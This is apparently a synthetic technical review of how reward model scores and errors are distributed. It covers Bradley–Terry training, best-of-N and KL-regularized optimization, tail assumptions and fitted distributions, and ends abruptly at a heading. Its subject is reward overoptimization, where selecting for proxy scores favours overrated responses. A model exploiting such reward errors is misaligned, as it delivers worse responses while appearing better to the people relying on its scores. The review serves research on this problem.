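# Empirical distributions of reward model scores and errors in language model outputs

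## Reward scores, reward errors and what theories assume about them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a score meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use these scores to steer language models, either by training a model towards high-scoring responses or by generating several responses and keeping the one that scores highest. Because the score only estimates quality, selecting for high scores favors overrated responses as well as good ones. If the selection is strong enough, overrated responses can outnumber good ones among the top scorers, so that higher scores go with worse responses. Researchers call this overoptimization.

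Whether it sets in, and how soon, depends on how scores and their errors are distributed over a language model's responses. Mathematical treatments need assumptions about these distributions to prove anything, and they tend to use convenient ones: bell-shaped scores, errors with thin tails, and errors unrelated to quality. Anyone with enough sampled responses can check whether these assumptions hold for real reward models.

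### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and treats each choice as the flip of a biased coin. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, write it as

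Pr(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)/β)),

where r_a and r_b are the true rewards of the two responses and β sets the amount of noise in the annotator's choices. With β = 1, two equally good responses each win half the time, a response that is better by 1 point wins 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 points wins 95% of the time.

Training replaces the unknown reward with a learned score. The developer takes a pretrained language model, gives it an output layer that produces a single number, and adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is done by minimizing the pairwise logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred response leads by 3 points, and 3.05 when it trails by 3.

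The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore recentered each reward model so that the starting model's responses had an average score of zero. The constant can also differ between prompts, because the formula only compares responses to the same prompt.

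The unit of the score is nearly as arbitrary. It depends on the noise in the labels. With β = 1, a gap of 1 point means the odds are about 2.7 to 1 that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response. Gao and colleagues labeled their pairs without noise, always marking the truly better response as preferred, so their labels didn't show how close each comparison was. They had to rescale the scores afterwards against a set of graded labels. A raw reward score of 4 can't be interpreted until both the zero and the unit have been set.

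### What optimization does with a score

The reference policy is the language model before any optimization, and the proxy score is the score that developers optimize. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N responses to a prompt from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This does not change the language model. Rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect which response the developer keeps. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds on this point. At N = 64, nearly half of the selected responses have proxy scores in the top 1% of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt.

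KL-regularized training changes the language model. It raises the average proxy score and subtracts a penalty, λ times the KL divergence between the new policy and the reference policy. KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved: draw responses from the new policy, take the logarithm of the ratio between their new and old probabilities, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The best possible solution has a closed form, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) set out in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*:

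new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(score/λ).

At λ = 0.5, scoring 1 point above another response multiplies a response's probability relative to the other by e², about 7.4. The size of the gaps between scores therefore matters here, as well as the order of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ.

Real training runs only approximate this solution. On a safety task and a summarization task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, gained much less reward than the optimum for the same KL divergence, while best-of-N came close to it. They also proved that the optimum's gain equals a covariance that one can compute from the reference policy's responses before any training. Scores under the reference policy are therefore worth studying, because their distribution determines what ideal optimization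 could achieve.

Best-of-N moves away from the reference policy too, and the usual formula for the distance is

KL divergence = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats for N = 4, 3.17 for N = 64 and 5.93 for N = 1,024. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two responses share a score. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and sometimes a loose one. For example, if the score is either pass or fail and half of all responses pass, even an enormous N can only restrict the policy to passing responses. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.93 at N = 1,024 and keeps growing. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) includes similar constructed cases, in which the true divergence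 levels off as N grows until sampling finds a rare high-reward response.

### Gold reward and error

Measuring the error in a reward model's score requires a second measurement that is treated as the truth, called the gold reward. Researchers get it from human ratings, from a check of correctness (such as whether a program passes its tests or an answer matches the known one), or from a stronger reward model. Gao and colleagues used a reward model because human labels cost too much in the quantities they needed. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, on which they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues used the same approach with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. This design can produce as many gold rewards as researchers need, but the errors it measures are disagreements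 between two neural networks, and a person might disagree with both. A correctness check avoids this problem but applies only where answers are right or wrong.

The error is the proxy score minus the gold reward, once both are on a common scale. The choice of scale can make the error appear to depend on response quality. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus unrelated noise, and the proxy and gold scores have a correlation of 0.6. If an analyst rescales both to a standard deviation of 1 before subtracting, the error will fall by 0.4 on average for each one-point increase in gold reward. The reward model would seem to underrate good responses and overrate bad ones, but only because the units changed. Any claim that error depends on quality therefore needs a stated scale or a measure that doesn't depend on scale.

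The calibration curve is such a measure. It gives the average gold reward of responses at each within-prompt rank of the proxy score, such as the median or the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues write the expected gold reward of best-of-N as a weighted average of this curve, where a response at quantile u has weight N·u^(N−1). A larger N puts more weight on the highest-ranked responses. Best-of-N can therefore get worse with more samples only if the curve falls somewhere.

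### Five assumptions and what rests on them

Theories differ mostly in what they assume about tails. The upper tail of a distribution is the probability of exceeding x, as a function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if this probability, multiplied by e^(tx), goes to infinity for every positive t, which means the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. A light tail shrinks at least exponentially fast. Being sub-Gaussian is stricter than having a light tail. It requires that, for some σ and every t, the average of exp(t × deviation from the mean) is at most exp(t²σ²/2), its value for a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The exponential distribution, for example, has a light tail but is not sub-Gaussian.

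| Assumption | What it means | Conclusion that rests on it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly Gaussian scores | Proxy score and gold reward together follow a two-dimensional bell curve, with positive correlation | Expected gold reward rises linearly with proxy score and never turns down | Gao and colleagues |
| Sub-Gaussian scores | Scores under the reference policy have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | At KL divergence K, the average score rises by at most σ√(2K) | Mroueh |
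| Light-tailed error | Large overestimates become rare at least exponentially fast | A policy that stays close to the reference policy can gain only a little score from error | Kwa and colleagues |
| Additive independent error | Proxy score equals gold reward plus noise unrelated to gold reward | If tails are also light and gold reward has no ceiling, gold reward grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks | Kwa and colleagues |
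| Constant error variance | Errors spread equally widely at every level of gold reward | With Gaussian error centered on zero, best-of-N never gets worse on average as N grows | Gui and colleagues |

The bound σ√(2K) applies to whichever quantity is sub-Gaussian. If that is the proxy score, the bound limits the gain in proxy score but doesn't determine how much of that gain is real. Mroueh stresses that no better algorithm can exceed the bound, and that only a score with fatter tails under the reference policy raises it, by a term proportional to K. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that the square root is only an upper limit, though researchers have often treated it as a law governing rewards. They give the optimum's exact gain as λ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

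As an example of the first two rows, suppose the proxy score and gold reward for one prompt are jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.6, each measured in its own standard deviations from its mean. The highest of 1,024 independent proxy scores averages about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gold reward of that response is 0.6 × 3.25, or about 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. The KL divergence is 5.93 nats, so the proxy gain can be at most √(2 × 5.93) = 3.44, and best-of-1,024 reaches 94% of that limit. A million samples would raise the expected proxy score to about 4.9 and the expected gold reward to about 2.9, and both would keep rising with more samples, but more and more slowly.

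Putting the same numbers in the additive form that Gao and colleagues use shows how much of the gain is error. Their formula splits each extra point of proxy score between gold reward and noise in proportion to their variances. A correlation of 0.6 means that gold reward makes up 0.6², or 36%, of the proxy's variance, and noise makes up the other 64%. In units of the gold reward's standard deviation, the winning response scores 5.42 above average, of which 1.95 is quality and 3.47 is error. Picking this response is still the right choice, even though the reward model greatly overrates it.

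Gao and colleagues instead observed that gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. They concluded that either the noise has a different distribution or something besides selection for noise affects the result. Heavy-tailed noise is one possible explanation. Another is dependence between error and quality, which can cause the decline even when the noise is Gaussian.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which gold reward follows a standard Gaussian. Responses with gold reward between −1 and 1 receive Gaussian noise with variance 4, and all others receive none. The error averages zero at every level of quality and its tail is light. Without noise, a response needs a gold reward above 6 to get a proxy score above 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. Noise lifts a response above 6 more than once in a thousand draws, so nearly every response scoring that high is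 a mediocre one with a large positive error. Kwa and colleagues say the average gold reward of responses above a proxy threshold approaches 0 as the threshold rises. Working through the Gaussian tails gives 1 instead, because the better noisy responses need slightly less noise to reach the threshold. In either case gold reward stops growing, whereas with independent light-tailed error it would grow without limit. Statisticians call error whose spread varies in this way heteroscedastic. Gui and colleagues show that if the spread is widest among bad responses, best-of-N can do worse than a random pick.

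### Tools for describing a distribution

A histogram, which counts the scores in each interval, is the natural plot to start with. It shows whether the distribution has one peak or several and whether it is skewed. It shows little about the tails, because the top 1% of 1,000 responses is only ten scores.

Skewness measures a distribution's asymmetry. It is the average of the cubed signed distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations. A symmetric distribution has zero skewness, while a long right tail makes skewness positive and a long left tail makes it negative. Negative skewness in reward scores means that the very bad responses lie further from the average than the very good ones do. Excess kurtosis uses the fourth power instead of the third and subtracts 3, so that a Gaussian has a value of zero. A uniform distribution has a value of −1.2 and an exponential one has 6. Kurtosis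 measures outliers, according to the reference work MathWorld, which corrects older textbooks that describe it as peakedness. Because the fourth power removes the sign, a batch of terrible responses raises kurtosis as much as a batch of spectacular ones. Kurtosis alone can therefore mislead when studying optimization, where only the upper tail matters.

The normal Q–Q plot shows the upper and lower tails separately. The analyst sorts the scores and plots each against the value expected at that position in a standard Gaussian sample of the same size. For six scores, those values are roughly −1.27, −0.64, −0.20, 0.20, 0.64 and 1.27. Gaussian data fall near a straight line, whose slope is the standard deviation and whose height at zero is the mean. If the points at the right end curve above the line, the upper tail is heavier than Gaussian; if they fall below it, the tail is lighter. A tail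 can be heavier than Gaussian and still be light, as with exponential data, which curve upwards on this plot. To test whether the upper tail was light or heavy, Kwa and colleagues also plotted the upper half of their scores against exponential quantiles, where a downward bend indicates a light tail.

The Hill estimator turns the question into a single number. It suits tails that follow a power law, meaning that the chance of exceeding x shrinks like x^(−α) for some tail exponent α. In the form that Belzile and Davison (2026) give in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, one picks a positive threshold u, takes the k values above it, and computes

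H = (1/k) × [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)].

H estimates 1/α, so a larger H means a heavier tail. For example, in a sample whose four highest scores are 20, 14, 11 and 10, the next highest score, 8, serves as the threshold. The natural logarithms of 20/8, 14/8, 11/8 and 10/8 are 0.916, 0.560, 0.318 and 0.223, and H is their average, about 0.50. The tail exponent α is therefore near 2, so each doubling of the score cuts the chance of exceeding it to about a quarter.

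Four values are far too few in practice. The standard error is roughly H/√k, here 0.25, and Belzile and Davison suggest using at least 20 values above the threshold. Lowering the threshold gives more values, but it also includes scores from the body of the distribution, which bias the estimate. Analysts therefore plot H for many thresholds and look for a range where it stays roughly constant.

A worse problem for reward scores is that the estimator depends on where zero is. Adding 100 to every score in the example lowers H to 0.05, an exponent near 20, while subtracting 5 instead raises it to 0.98, an exponent near 1. All three versions of the scores fit the comparisons that trained the reward model equally well. A Hill estimate on raw reward scores therefore means little unless its author also reports how the scores were centered.

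A positive H also does not prove that a tail is heavy, because the formula gives a positive number for any data. On Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, H is about 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%, and it keeps falling slowly towards zero without reaching a plateau. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) shows the same problem with log-normal data, where the true value of 1/α is zero. A log-normal tail is still heavy, because it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, but it does not follow a power law. A Hill plot that drifts to zero therefore cannot rule out a log-normal tail.

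### One prompt or many

These tools can describe many responses to one prompt or pooled responses to many prompts, and the two distributions can have very different shapes. For example, suppose the scores for two prompts are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for the first prompt and 6 for the second. Pooling equal numbers of responses from each gives a histogram with two humps and a standard deviation of 3.2. A score of 4 is four standard deviations above the mean for the first prompt but two below the mean for the second.

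Differences in spread between prompts are harder to see. Suppose every prompt's scores are Gaussian with mean zero, but half the responses come from prompts with standard deviation 1 and half from prompts with standard deviation 3. The pooled scores have one peak, no skew and an excess kurtosis of 1.9. An analyst who looked only at the pooled scores would report tails heavier than Gaussian, even though no single prompt has them.

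Best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt distribution determines its effect. KL-regularized training also compares responses to the same prompt, but it uses the same λ for every prompt. With Gaussian scores, the ideal solution raises a prompt's average score by σ²/λ, so a prompt with three times the standard deviation gets nine times the gain and nine times the KL divergence. The pooled distribution shows how common a given score is across a whole workload, which matters when every response below a fixed cutoff is discarded. It can also make a reward model look better than it is, since a proxy that merely recognizes easy prompts will correlate with gold reward in the pool while ranking the responses to each prompt no better than chance.

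### Bounded scores

A score that is bounded above is always light-tailed by the definition above, because the probability of exceeding any value past its maximum is zero, and zero multiplied by e^(tx) is still zero. This covers correctness checks, which give 0 or 1, and any score that a developer maps into a fixed range.

Strictly speaking, every reward model has a maximum score, because a language model reads a limited number of tokens and so has finitely many possible inputs. Mroueh describes reward models as unbounded by construction because their final layer is linear and sets no limit on the score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that scores are bounded, and call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers. For example, suppose scores follow a power law with exponent 2 that starts at 1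 and is cut off at 1,000. Without the cutoff, only one draw in a million would exceed 1,000, so the cutoff has only about a 1% chance of affecting a sample of 10,000 responses. With any realistic amount of sampling, an optimizer would effectively face a heavy tail.

Some methods look for heavy tails in bounded scores by redefining the term. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) takes scores with a maximum of 1, measures each response's distance from that maximum, and applies the Hill estimator to 1 divided by the distance. An estimate of 1 then corresponds to about 1% of responses scoring within 0.01 of the maximum, and an estimate of 2 to about 10%. A heavy tail in this sense means that near-perfect scores are common, rather than the usual meaning that a few scores are extremely large.

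## Gold scores of 8,192 responses to the same prompt

For a study from September 2026, Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, about a million in all. Each prompt has about 82 scores in its top 1%, enough to give some idea of its upper tail. The researchers mainly studied how the amount of training data limits the gold reward that a developer can gain by optimizing a reward model. Their theory assumes Gaussian gold rewards, and they checked this assumption on four of the prompts.

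### The experiment

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, wrote the responses. The researchers sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and limited each response to 1,024 tokens. The prompts are opening messages that people typed into LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots. About a third of the test prompts concern coding, 11% mathematics and 6% creative writing.

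The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. According to the model card of its predecessor, NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, a higher score means higher quality only among responses to the same prompt. This makes the study's averages harder to interpret, because Aouad and colleagues subtracted each prompt's mean gold score but divided every prompt's gains by one common standard deviation. Prompts with widely spread scores therefore have more weight in the averages.

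The researchers generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 other prompts and paired them off into 300,000 comparisons. They trained the proxies, which have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on M of these comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. They increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest training set to 1,000 in the largest. Each parameter update used 600 comparisons, so the number of updates also rose, from 1 to 500. Any effect of M therefore combines the effects of more comparisons, more prompts and more updates.

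In most settings, the label always favored the response with the higher gold score. In the others, the researchers drew each label at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. A gap of about 0.7 points between the two responses in every pair would produce the same rate.

### Four prompts, all skewed to the left

Aouad and colleagues chose the four prompts by topic and question number, without looking at the rewards. The prompts are about scrolling with AutoHotkey (a scripting tool), a modal-logic agent, topics for motivational stories, and questions from a railway recruitment exam.

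None of the four distributions is Gaussian. Skewness ranges from −0.75 to −0.22, so the longer tail is on the low side for every prompt. The creative-writing prompt is the most skewed and has an excess kurtosis of 1.19. These values are too large to be explained by chance, because in Gaussian samples of 8,192 the standard error is √(6/8,192), or about 0.03, for skewness and √(24/8,192), or about 0.05, for excess kurtosis. The Q–Q plots also depart from the straight line, particularly in the tails. Still, the skew is moderate compared with that of an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2.

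The limit of 1,024 tokens may have contributed to the skew. A response that breaks off in the middle of a program or story probably scores badly, and a small share of such responses would be enough to create a left tail. The skew would then depend on the sampling settings as much as on the language model or the reward model.

The plots cover only four prompts, 3% of the test set, and the study used one language model to write the responses and one reward model to judge them. Other models could produce differently shaped distributions. The plots also show gold scores rather than errors. A skewed distribution of gold scores is compatible with any distribution of errors, so the plots aren't evidence for or against theories that assume light-tailed or independent error. The study's comparison of proxy gains with gold gains is more direct evidence about the error.

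### What left skew can mean for best-of-N

Best-of-N selects from the top of the distribution, and left-skewed distributions often have a short upper tail. A standard correction for skewness shifts the Gaussian quantile z by (z² − 1) × skewness/6. The 99th percentile of a Gaussian distribution lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The correction lowers this to 2.16 for a skewness of −0.22 and to 1.77 for a skewness of −0.75. More samples would then improve the best score less than a Gaussian forecast predicts. But the correction becomes unreliable further into the tail, and the best of 8,192 responses lies in roughly the top 0.01%.

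Skewness and kurtosis don't determine the shape of the upper tail, because the lower tail alone can produce both negative skewness and excess kurtosis. Suppose 92% of responses have Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 8% are failures, whose scores are Gaussian with mean −3 and the same standard deviation. This mixture has a skewness of −0.78 and an excess kurtosis of 1.20, almost the same as the values for the creative-writing prompt. On average, its best response out of 8,192 scores 4.0 points above the mean, while a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would give 4.9.

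If one response in 2,000 is now brilliant, with a score around 5, skewness barely changes, to −0.74, and excess kurtosis rises only to 1.31, but the best of 8,192 responses averages 6.1 points above the mean. The Gaussian forecast, which was too high without the brilliant responses, is now too low. A Q–Q plot would show the difference. Aouad and colleagues note departures in the tails of their plots but do not classify the upper tail as light or heavy.

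Without the brilliant responses, the top of the mixture is practically Gaussian, even though the whole is not. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) assumes only that scores follow a Gaussian curve above some cutoff. At very large N, the growth of best-of-N scores depends on the type of upper tail. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives separate laws for Gaussian-like tails, power-law tails and tails that end at a maximum. A skewness of −0.75 is compatible with all three types of tail.

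### Why the law can hold without Gaussian scores

In the theory, every possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. A policy may use M comparisons and move a KL divergence of K from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues proved that its average reward can then rise by at most

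σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

This is the familiar bound σ√(2K) if K is the smaller term, but if the amount of data is the limiting factor, the gain grows no faster than about √(log M).

The proof of the data limit is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. They contain no information about any other response, whose expected reward therefore stays at the average. So the policy can gain at most the average of Z, where Z is the largest amount by which an admissible response from the comparisons exceeds the mean, or zero if none does. There are at most 2pM such responses on average. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × deviation) over these responses, and each term averages e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

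gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and choosing the best t turns the right-hand side into σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

The proof uses the Gaussian assumption only to calculate the average of e^(t × deviation). It still works if that average is at most e^(t²σ²/2), which is the sub-Gaussian condition. The proof uses only positive values of t, so it allows a long lower tail. In the mixture with 8% failures, the condition holds with σ equal to the standard deviation, so left-skewed scores can obey the same bound as Gaussian ones.

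However, the bound only excludes faster growth. Uniformly distributed scores are also sub-Gaussian, yet the best of them is never more than 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, however many there are. Aouad and colleagues used the known growth of the maximum of Gaussian samples to show that the gain can reach this rate. Mroueh likewise gets a matching lower bound for best-of-N by assuming an upper tail at least as heavy as a Gaussian's. The left skew on the four prompts raises doubts about whether the scores have such a tail.

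The lower bound also requires a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses. For M = 300,000 that is 774 responses, and the exact labels give their complete ranking. In the experiment, each training response appeared in only one comparison, and the test responses were not in the proxies' training data. If rewards were independent, as the theory assumes, the training data would be useless for ranking new responses. Real proxies can rank them because similar texts tend to have similar rewards. The theory suggests the form of the law but is not a derivation of it for this experiment.

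### How well the data pick out √(log M)

For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold reward, and recorded the gain over a single random response. They then fitted a + b × f(M) to the gains for ten proxies of the same size, using four different functions for f. For the 0.6B proxy with exact labels, R², the share of the variation the fit accounts for, was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. These values are strong evidence against M and √M, but they barely distinguish √(log M) from log M.

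R² could hardly have distinguished log M from √(log M). Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, log M rises from 6.4 to 12.6 and √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55. With ten points evenly spaced in √(log M), like those in the study, perfect data from one law would fit the other with an R² of 0.998. At 30 million comparisons, 100 times the study's maximum, log M would predict a total rise only about 10% larger than √(log M) would.

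The researchers repeated the fits with noisy labels, with larger proxies and with exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 responses to imitate ideal KL-regularized training. Some of the tilting results are below, with p-values from paired t-tests that compare the two fits, corrected for multiple testing.

| Proxy | Labels | R² for √(log M) | R² for log M | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
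| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.708 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

With exact labels, the tests favor √(log M) over log M at the 5% level for both larger proxies (1.7B and 4B), under best-of-N and tilting. Noisy labels make the two laws harder to distinguish, and for the 0.6B proxy log M fits slightly better. Aouad and colleagues suspect that noise has to average out over more comparisons before the law shows clearly.

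Of the four candidates, √(log M) flattens the fastest, but none levels off completely. When √(log M) fits best, the true curve may therefore follow it or flatten even more. With exact labels and best-of-N, the R² of √(log M) falls from 0.992 for the 0.6B proxy to 0.972 for the 4B proxy, possibly because the better proxies approach a ceiling. That ceiling could come from a short upper tail in the gold scores or from the experiment stopping at N = 8,192. If gold reward was still rising at that point for the best proxies, their recorded peaks are too low and the curve is too flat.

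*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of scaling laws, notes that the choice of equation and training setup can change a study's conclusions. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also reports a high R² but does not treat this as proof of a universal law, because the study used a sparse grid of models, used the same evaluator to select checkpoints and measure the gains, and did not repeat runs with other random seeds. Similar cautions apply to ten proxies that saw the same prompts in the same order, especially as the same gold scores were used to pick the best N and measure the gain.

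A good fit doesn't reveal the shape of the tail either. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) picked the best of N texts by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, and found that the average winning score closely followed √(log N) at six values of N from 1 to 30. But ROUGE can't exceed 1, so this growth must eventually stop. If the scores were uniform, and so had no tails, the average winning score would still fit √(log N) at the same six values with an R² of 0.997.

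## Score distributions fitted by methods that allocate samples

Drawing 8,192 responses to every prompt takes too much compute outside an experiment. Several methods draw fewer and try to concentrate them where they are likely to raise the best score. To predict the scores of responses not yet drawn, each method fits a distribution to the proxy scores it already has, not to errors. The papers on these methods cover more prompts and reward models than Aouad and colleagues did, but mostly with far fewer scores per prompt.

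### Why the decision depends on the upper tail

If the best score so far is z, another response helps only if it scores above z. For Gaussian scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected gain is

σ × [φ(a) − a × (1 − Φ(a))], with a = (z − μ)/σ,

where φ is the density of a standard Gaussian and Φ its cumulative distribution. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and z = 2, the gain is 0.0085. If σ is 1.3 instead, the gain is 0.035, about four times as much. A modest error in the fit can therefore reverse the decision to keep sampling.

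*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) uses such forecasts to divide a budget of responses among prompts. In its main experiment, five prompts share 600 responses, and each first gets 90. The method then fits a distribution to each prompt's 90 scores, simulates further draws, and assigns the remaining 150 responses one at a time to the prompt with the largest predicted gain. The paper illustrates the benefit with two pass-or-fail prompts, one where 95% of attempts succeed and one where 5% do. Giving each prompt 25 attempts solves an average of 1.72 prompts. Giving each prompt 10 attempts and the other 30 to whichever is still unsolved raises the average to 1.87.

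Other methods allocate samples differently. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, draw responses to a single prompt one at a time and stop when the predicted gain falls below a fixed penalty per response. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, draw one batch and then decide whether a second is worth the extra computation and waiting time. The method in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* generates several openings of a response and predicts which one would lead to the highest score if sampled many times.

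### Fitting one Gaussian to all the scores

Wan and colleagues assume that the scores for a prompt are Gaussian with unknown mean and variance. They start with three responses, update their estimates after each new one, and stop after at most 32. After k scores, their forecast for the next score is a Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With three scores, this distribution has a heavy, power-law tail with exponent 2. The tail reflects uncertainty about the mean and variance, and becomes lighter as scores accumulate.

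Wan and colleagues support the Gaussian assumption with histograms of scores from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the predecessor of the gold model that Aouad and colleagues used. Pooled over prompts, the scores of correct answers and of incorrect answers each look roughly Gaussian. For single prompts, Wan and colleagues show one roughly Gaussian histogram, which they call typical, and one with mostly high scores and a few very low ones, which they call occasional. They do not report a normality test or how many prompts fit each pattern. The pooled histograms are also weak evidence, because pooling can hide the shape of each prompt's distribution.

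Even a formal test would have had little power at the sample sizes the method uses. With 32 scores, the standard error of skewness is about 0.43, so the strongest skew Aouad and colleagues found would be less than two standard errors from zero. Wan and colleagues also appeal to the central limit theorem, under which sums of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian, but they don't show that a reward score is such a sum.

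Jacobson and colleagues ran a much larger test with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three reward models and two sets of 100 prompts. They used 960 scores per prompt in each of the 24 combinations. They repeatedly drew a small batch of scores, fitted several distributions to it, and compared the percentile each distribution gave the batch's best score with that score's percentile among 480 other scores for the same prompt.

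The comparison has a known average answer. After N responses, the next one is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1, so it beats the previous best with probability 1/(N + 1). Subtracting the reported biases gives the share of responses that each fitted distribution places above the best score, averaged over the 24 combinations:

| Batch size | True share | Gaussian | Two Gaussians | Kernel density | Shifted exponential |
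|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.3% | 6.6% | 3.2% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 1.1% |
| 240 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

A kernel density estimate replaces each observed score with a small Gaussian bump and adds them up. The shifted exponential is fitted to e^score above the batch's median, so the fitted upper tail of the score itself falls off much faster than a Gaussian's.

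With 240 scores, the single Gaussian overestimates the share of responses that score above the best of them by a factor of more than four. If the scores were Gaussian, the fitted and true shares would nearly agree at this batch size. The close match with 15 scores is partly luck, since the same calculation on Gaussian data would give about 5%. On average, then, the real upper tails are thinner than those of a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation.

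Low outliers would produce this pattern, because they widen the fitted Gaussian on both sides. A Gaussian fitted to the previous section's mixture with 8% failures would place about 1.2% of responses above the best of 240. But these are averages, so a minority of strongly skewed prompts could account for much of the bias. The scores also come in a low-precision number format, so only 6% to 40% of a prompt's 960 values are distinct on average, depending on the combination. This makes the very top of the distribution less precise.

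### Fitting the upper tail alone

The tail-guided search avoids this problem by fitting a Gaussian only to the highest scores. The idea was checked on two openings, each 100 tokens long, that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had written for a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Each opening was completed 5,000 times, and Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the results. These distributions are narrower in scope than the within-prompt ones, because all 5,000 responses in each share their first 100 tokens.

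On a Q–Q plot of all the scores, a Gaussian gave an R² of 0.985 for one opening and 0.971 for the other. For the top 20%, a Gaussian truncated at the same point gave 0.996 and 0.999. R² is always high on such plots because both axes are sorted, and a narrower range is easier to fit. However, an exponential tail plotted against a Gaussian truncated at the Gaussian's 80th percentile would give only about 0.975, so the measured 0.996 and 0.999 favor a Gaussian tail over an exponential one, at least within the range covered by 5,000 samples.

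The developers plotted histograms for nine more openings, from randomly chosen AIME 2024 questions. The bodies are skewed and some have several peaks, but the top 20% follows the fitted Gaussian curve closely. The developers judged these nine fits by eye and called the assumption "strictly" validated. That claim is too strong for eleven openings written by one small model and scored by one reward model.

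Jacobson and colleagues provide independent, partly unintended evidence against an exponential tail. One of their reward models, ArmoRM, gives scores with a typical within-prompt standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.01. Over such small differences, e^score is almost linear, so without rescaling, their shifted exponential becomes an ordinary exponential tail on the score. That fit assigned too much probability above the best score. With batches of 80, its error was more than 1.5 times that of the rescaled fit in all eight combinations that used ArmoRM. They also tried the generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for both heavy and light tails, and found it less accurate at every batch size. They don't report its fitted shape parameter, which would have given an estimate of how heavy the tail was for each prompt.

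The scores in the table can have a Gaussian upper tail even though a Gaussian fits them poorly overall, because the tail can follow a Gaussian with a smaller standard deviation than the full set of scores. In the mixture with 8% failures, the overall standard deviation is 1.29, but the upper tail behaves like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1. A normality test on a large sample would reject this distribution because of its lower half, but a Gaussian matched to its 90th and 99th percentiles predicts the best score among 8 samples and among 1,000 samples to within 0.01.

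A Gaussian can also fit a small sample well but greatly underestimate the best score among many responses. Suppose scores follow a standard Gaussian except that one response in 500 scores 6. A sample of 90 has an 84% chance of containing no such response, in which case it looks Gaussian. These rare responses raise the average best score among 8 responses only from 1.42 to 1.50, but among 1,000 responses they raise it from 3.2 to about 5.6.

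### Which scores matter at N = 8 and at N = 1,000

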